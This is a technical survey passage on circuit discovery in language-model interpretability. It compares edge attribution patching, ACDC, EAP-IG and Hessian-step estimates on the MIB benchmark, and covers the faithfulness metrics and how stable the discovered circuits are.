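Feng and colleagues found that loss failed to predict quality in a 3.1-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They pruned its language component in four ways and retrained each version, and the two versions with the lowest loss before retraining had the lowest scores afterward. But the four versions' average scores on five benchmarks differed by less than half a point, and each came from a single run, so the ordering could easily be due to chance.

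### Why an approximation recovered more of the known circuits

In interpretability, edge attribution patching was better overall than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand, even though its scores explained only 27% of the variation in exact effects. Syed and colleagues varied how many edges each method kept and plotted the share of the known circuit's edges it found against the share of other edges it wrongly included. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Edge attribution patching had the largest area on two of the three tasks.

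Errors in the estimated effect sizes don't matter if the circuit's edges still score higher than the rest. On the John and Mary task, only six edges outside the known circuit had scores above 0.25 in absolute value. This explains how poor estimates can still identify the circuit well, but not why they did better than ACDC's exact measurements.

Syed and colleagues note that circuits found by hand are imperfect, which adds noise to the comparison. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a small model trained to implement a known circuit. The area under the curve was 0.73 for edge attribution patching and only 0.28 for exact patching of each edge, so errors in the reference circuit can't fully explain why exact patching scores lower. But 0.28 is well below chance, and reversing the ranking would raise it to 0.72. That looks more like a problem with the signs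 of the effects than a lack of information in them.

ACDC's greedy search may be another cause. In the two-neuron example, it keeps only one of the neurons, even though their first-order scores are equal. If the hand-found circuit includes both, ACDC misses half of it, but its smaller circuit may work nearly as well. This would fit the earlier finding that ACDC's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour much better than those from edge attribution patching.

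The selection rule also matters. Edge attribution patching ranks every edge, while ACDC gives a separate circuit for each threshold and can't restore an edge it has removed. Syed and colleagues compared the two methods, which differ in both their scores and their selection rules, so we can't tell from their result which difference helped.

### The MIB benchmark

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, scores circuits on what they do instead of how closely they match a human's answer. Mueller and colleagues used four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and four tasks: the John and Mary task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. They used a model for a task only if it answered at least 75% of the questions correctly.

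For each circuit, they replace everything outside it with values from a contrasting prompt and calculate its faithfulness:

f = (M(circuit) − M(empty circuit)) / (M(full model) − M(empty circuit)),

where M is the logit difference. If the full model has a logit difference of 4, the empty circuit 0 and the circuit 3, then f is 0.75. A circuit can also exceed 1. If it leaves out the heads that lower the right answer's logit and reaches a difference of 8, f is 2.

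They measure f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so it is higher for circuits that do the task better than the model itself. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so any difference from the model counts against the circuit. CMD is the better measure for a researcher who wants to explain what the model does.

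Both measures depend mostly on large circuits, because half of the area comes from circuits with more than 50% of the edges. A method whose circuits are useless up to 2% of the edges and perfect from 5% upwards would have a CMD of only about 0.035, close to the best scores on the benchmark. Edge attribution patching scored 0.03 for GPT-2 on the John and Mary task, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. This score is therefore compatible with its poor results in earlier tests that kept only 2.5% to 3.4% of the edges.

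EAP-IG, which averages gradients over blends of the two prompts at the input, did best overall on both measures. The choice of replacement value also had a large effect. When Mueller and colleagues computed edge attribution scores with average activations instead of values from the contrasting prompt, the CMD for GPT-2 rose from 0.03 to 0.29. They had expected this because the benchmark uses contrasting prompts.

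Exact patching of single edges was not consistently the best method. It had the lowest CMD for GPT-2 on the John and Mary task (0.02), but for Qwen2.5-0.5B its CMD was 0.49, against 0.15 for edge attribution patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once. They add that a method that learns which edges to keep, and so considers many together, didn't come first either.

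### Whether exact patching is the right target

This result raises an objection to much of the research on attribution patching. Researchers judge scores by how closely they match activation patching, but if exact patching doesn't give the best circuits, a closer match may not be useful. The exact effect is also a doubtful standard because it depends on the replacement value, and because self-repair can hide the importance of a component the model relies on.

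A later experiment by Zhang and Wang partly addresses this. They estimated the effect of each edge separately with five Hessian steps and used these estimates to build circuits for MIB. The table compares their CPR scores (higher is better) with those in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which covers a competition based on MIB.

| Scores used | GPT-2, John and Mary | Qwen2.5-0.5B, John and Mary | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
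|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Five Hessian steps | 2.24 | 1.76 | 1.33 |

The two studies used different test examples, but Zhang and Wang also ran the first two methods and got almost the same CPR scores, so the comparison is reasonable. Hessian steps estimate what exact patching measures, which is the effect of changing one edge on its own. The two methods got similar results for GPT-2, but Hessian steps did much better than exact patching for Qwen. Testing edges one at a time can't explain this gap, because both methods do it. The small number of examples is a more likely reason for exact patching's poor results.

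In five of the six combinations of model and task that Zhang and Wang report, the Hessian steps beat both edge attribution patching and EAP-IG on CPR and CMD. So better estimates of single removals usually gave better circuits. The exception was Gemma-2-2B on the John and Mary task, where EAP-IG reached a CPR of 3.29 and the Hessian steps reached 2.15. EAP-IG changes all the activations together, so its scores include some of the interactions that matter when the components outside a circuit all change at once.

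GIM modifies the backward pass to account for interacting attention scores. Edin and colleagues designed it to find faithful circuits and tested it on MIB by using it in place of ordinary backpropagation in edge attribution patching. Zhang and Wang instead counted how many of the most important single heads it found, and it did worse than attribution patching in 17 of 18 comparisons. On factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, its top five heads included 24% of the true top five, compared with 46% for attribution patching. A researcher who wants to know what one head does should therefore not choose a method by its MIB score.

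The objection is thus strongest against using single removals to predict joint ones. It isn't a reason to abandon exact removal as a standard, since MIB itself measures faithfulness by patching the activations of everything outside the circuit. But Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness can't show whether a circuit contains every component that matters. For example, a circuit with only one of two redundant heads can be fully faithful while leaving out half of the mechanism.

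### Combining and learning scores

Some later methods improve circuits without trying to estimate individual effects more accurately. One team in the competition averaged the scores from edge attribution patching, two versions of EAP-IG, and Edge Pruning, which learns a gate for every edge. The average reached CPR scores of 2.43, 1.88 and 1.19 on the three tests in the table, beating EAP-IG on all three. If the methods' errors are partly independent, averaging should cancel some of them.

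*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradient in edge attribution patching and EAP-IG with RelP's propagation coefficients, and reports that this works well for edges between large components. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns the scores by training, and finds that the rankings from different methods disagree mainly about MLPs. The estimates from RelP and the ordinary gradient also differed most for MLPs.

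### Stability of discovered circuits

A circuit can be faithful on one set of prompts, but repeating the analysis on another set can produce a quite different circuit. Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits found with EAP-IG differ in this way. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 89 have an index of about 0.8.

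Paraphrasing the prompts gave circuits with an average index of 0.80 and an average error of 0.15 in reproducing the model's behaviour. Bootstrap resampling draws a new dataset from the original prompts, so some appear several times and others not at all. It gave an average error of 0.44, the highest of the resampling methods tested. Circuits were also less stable in larger models.

Any method that keeps the top k edges will have some of this instability. If many edges have almost the same score near the cutoff, a slightly different sample of prompts can change which ones are kept. The rise in error suggests that these edges often aren't interchangeable. The approximation adds to the instability. Méloux and colleagues found that scores from edge attribution patching fluctuated more, relative to their size, than exact effects did.

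As a remedy, another team in the competition recomputed EAP-IG scores on many bootstrap resamples of the data and dropped the edges whose sign kept changing. It also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores, and chose the edges with an optimisation method instead of a greedy one. Arad and colleagues report that this gave a higher CPR than plain EAP-IG in seven of nine combinations of model and task. But for Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions, the CMD rose from 0.14 to 0.45. That task has only 110 training examples, which may be too few to tell which signs are stable.
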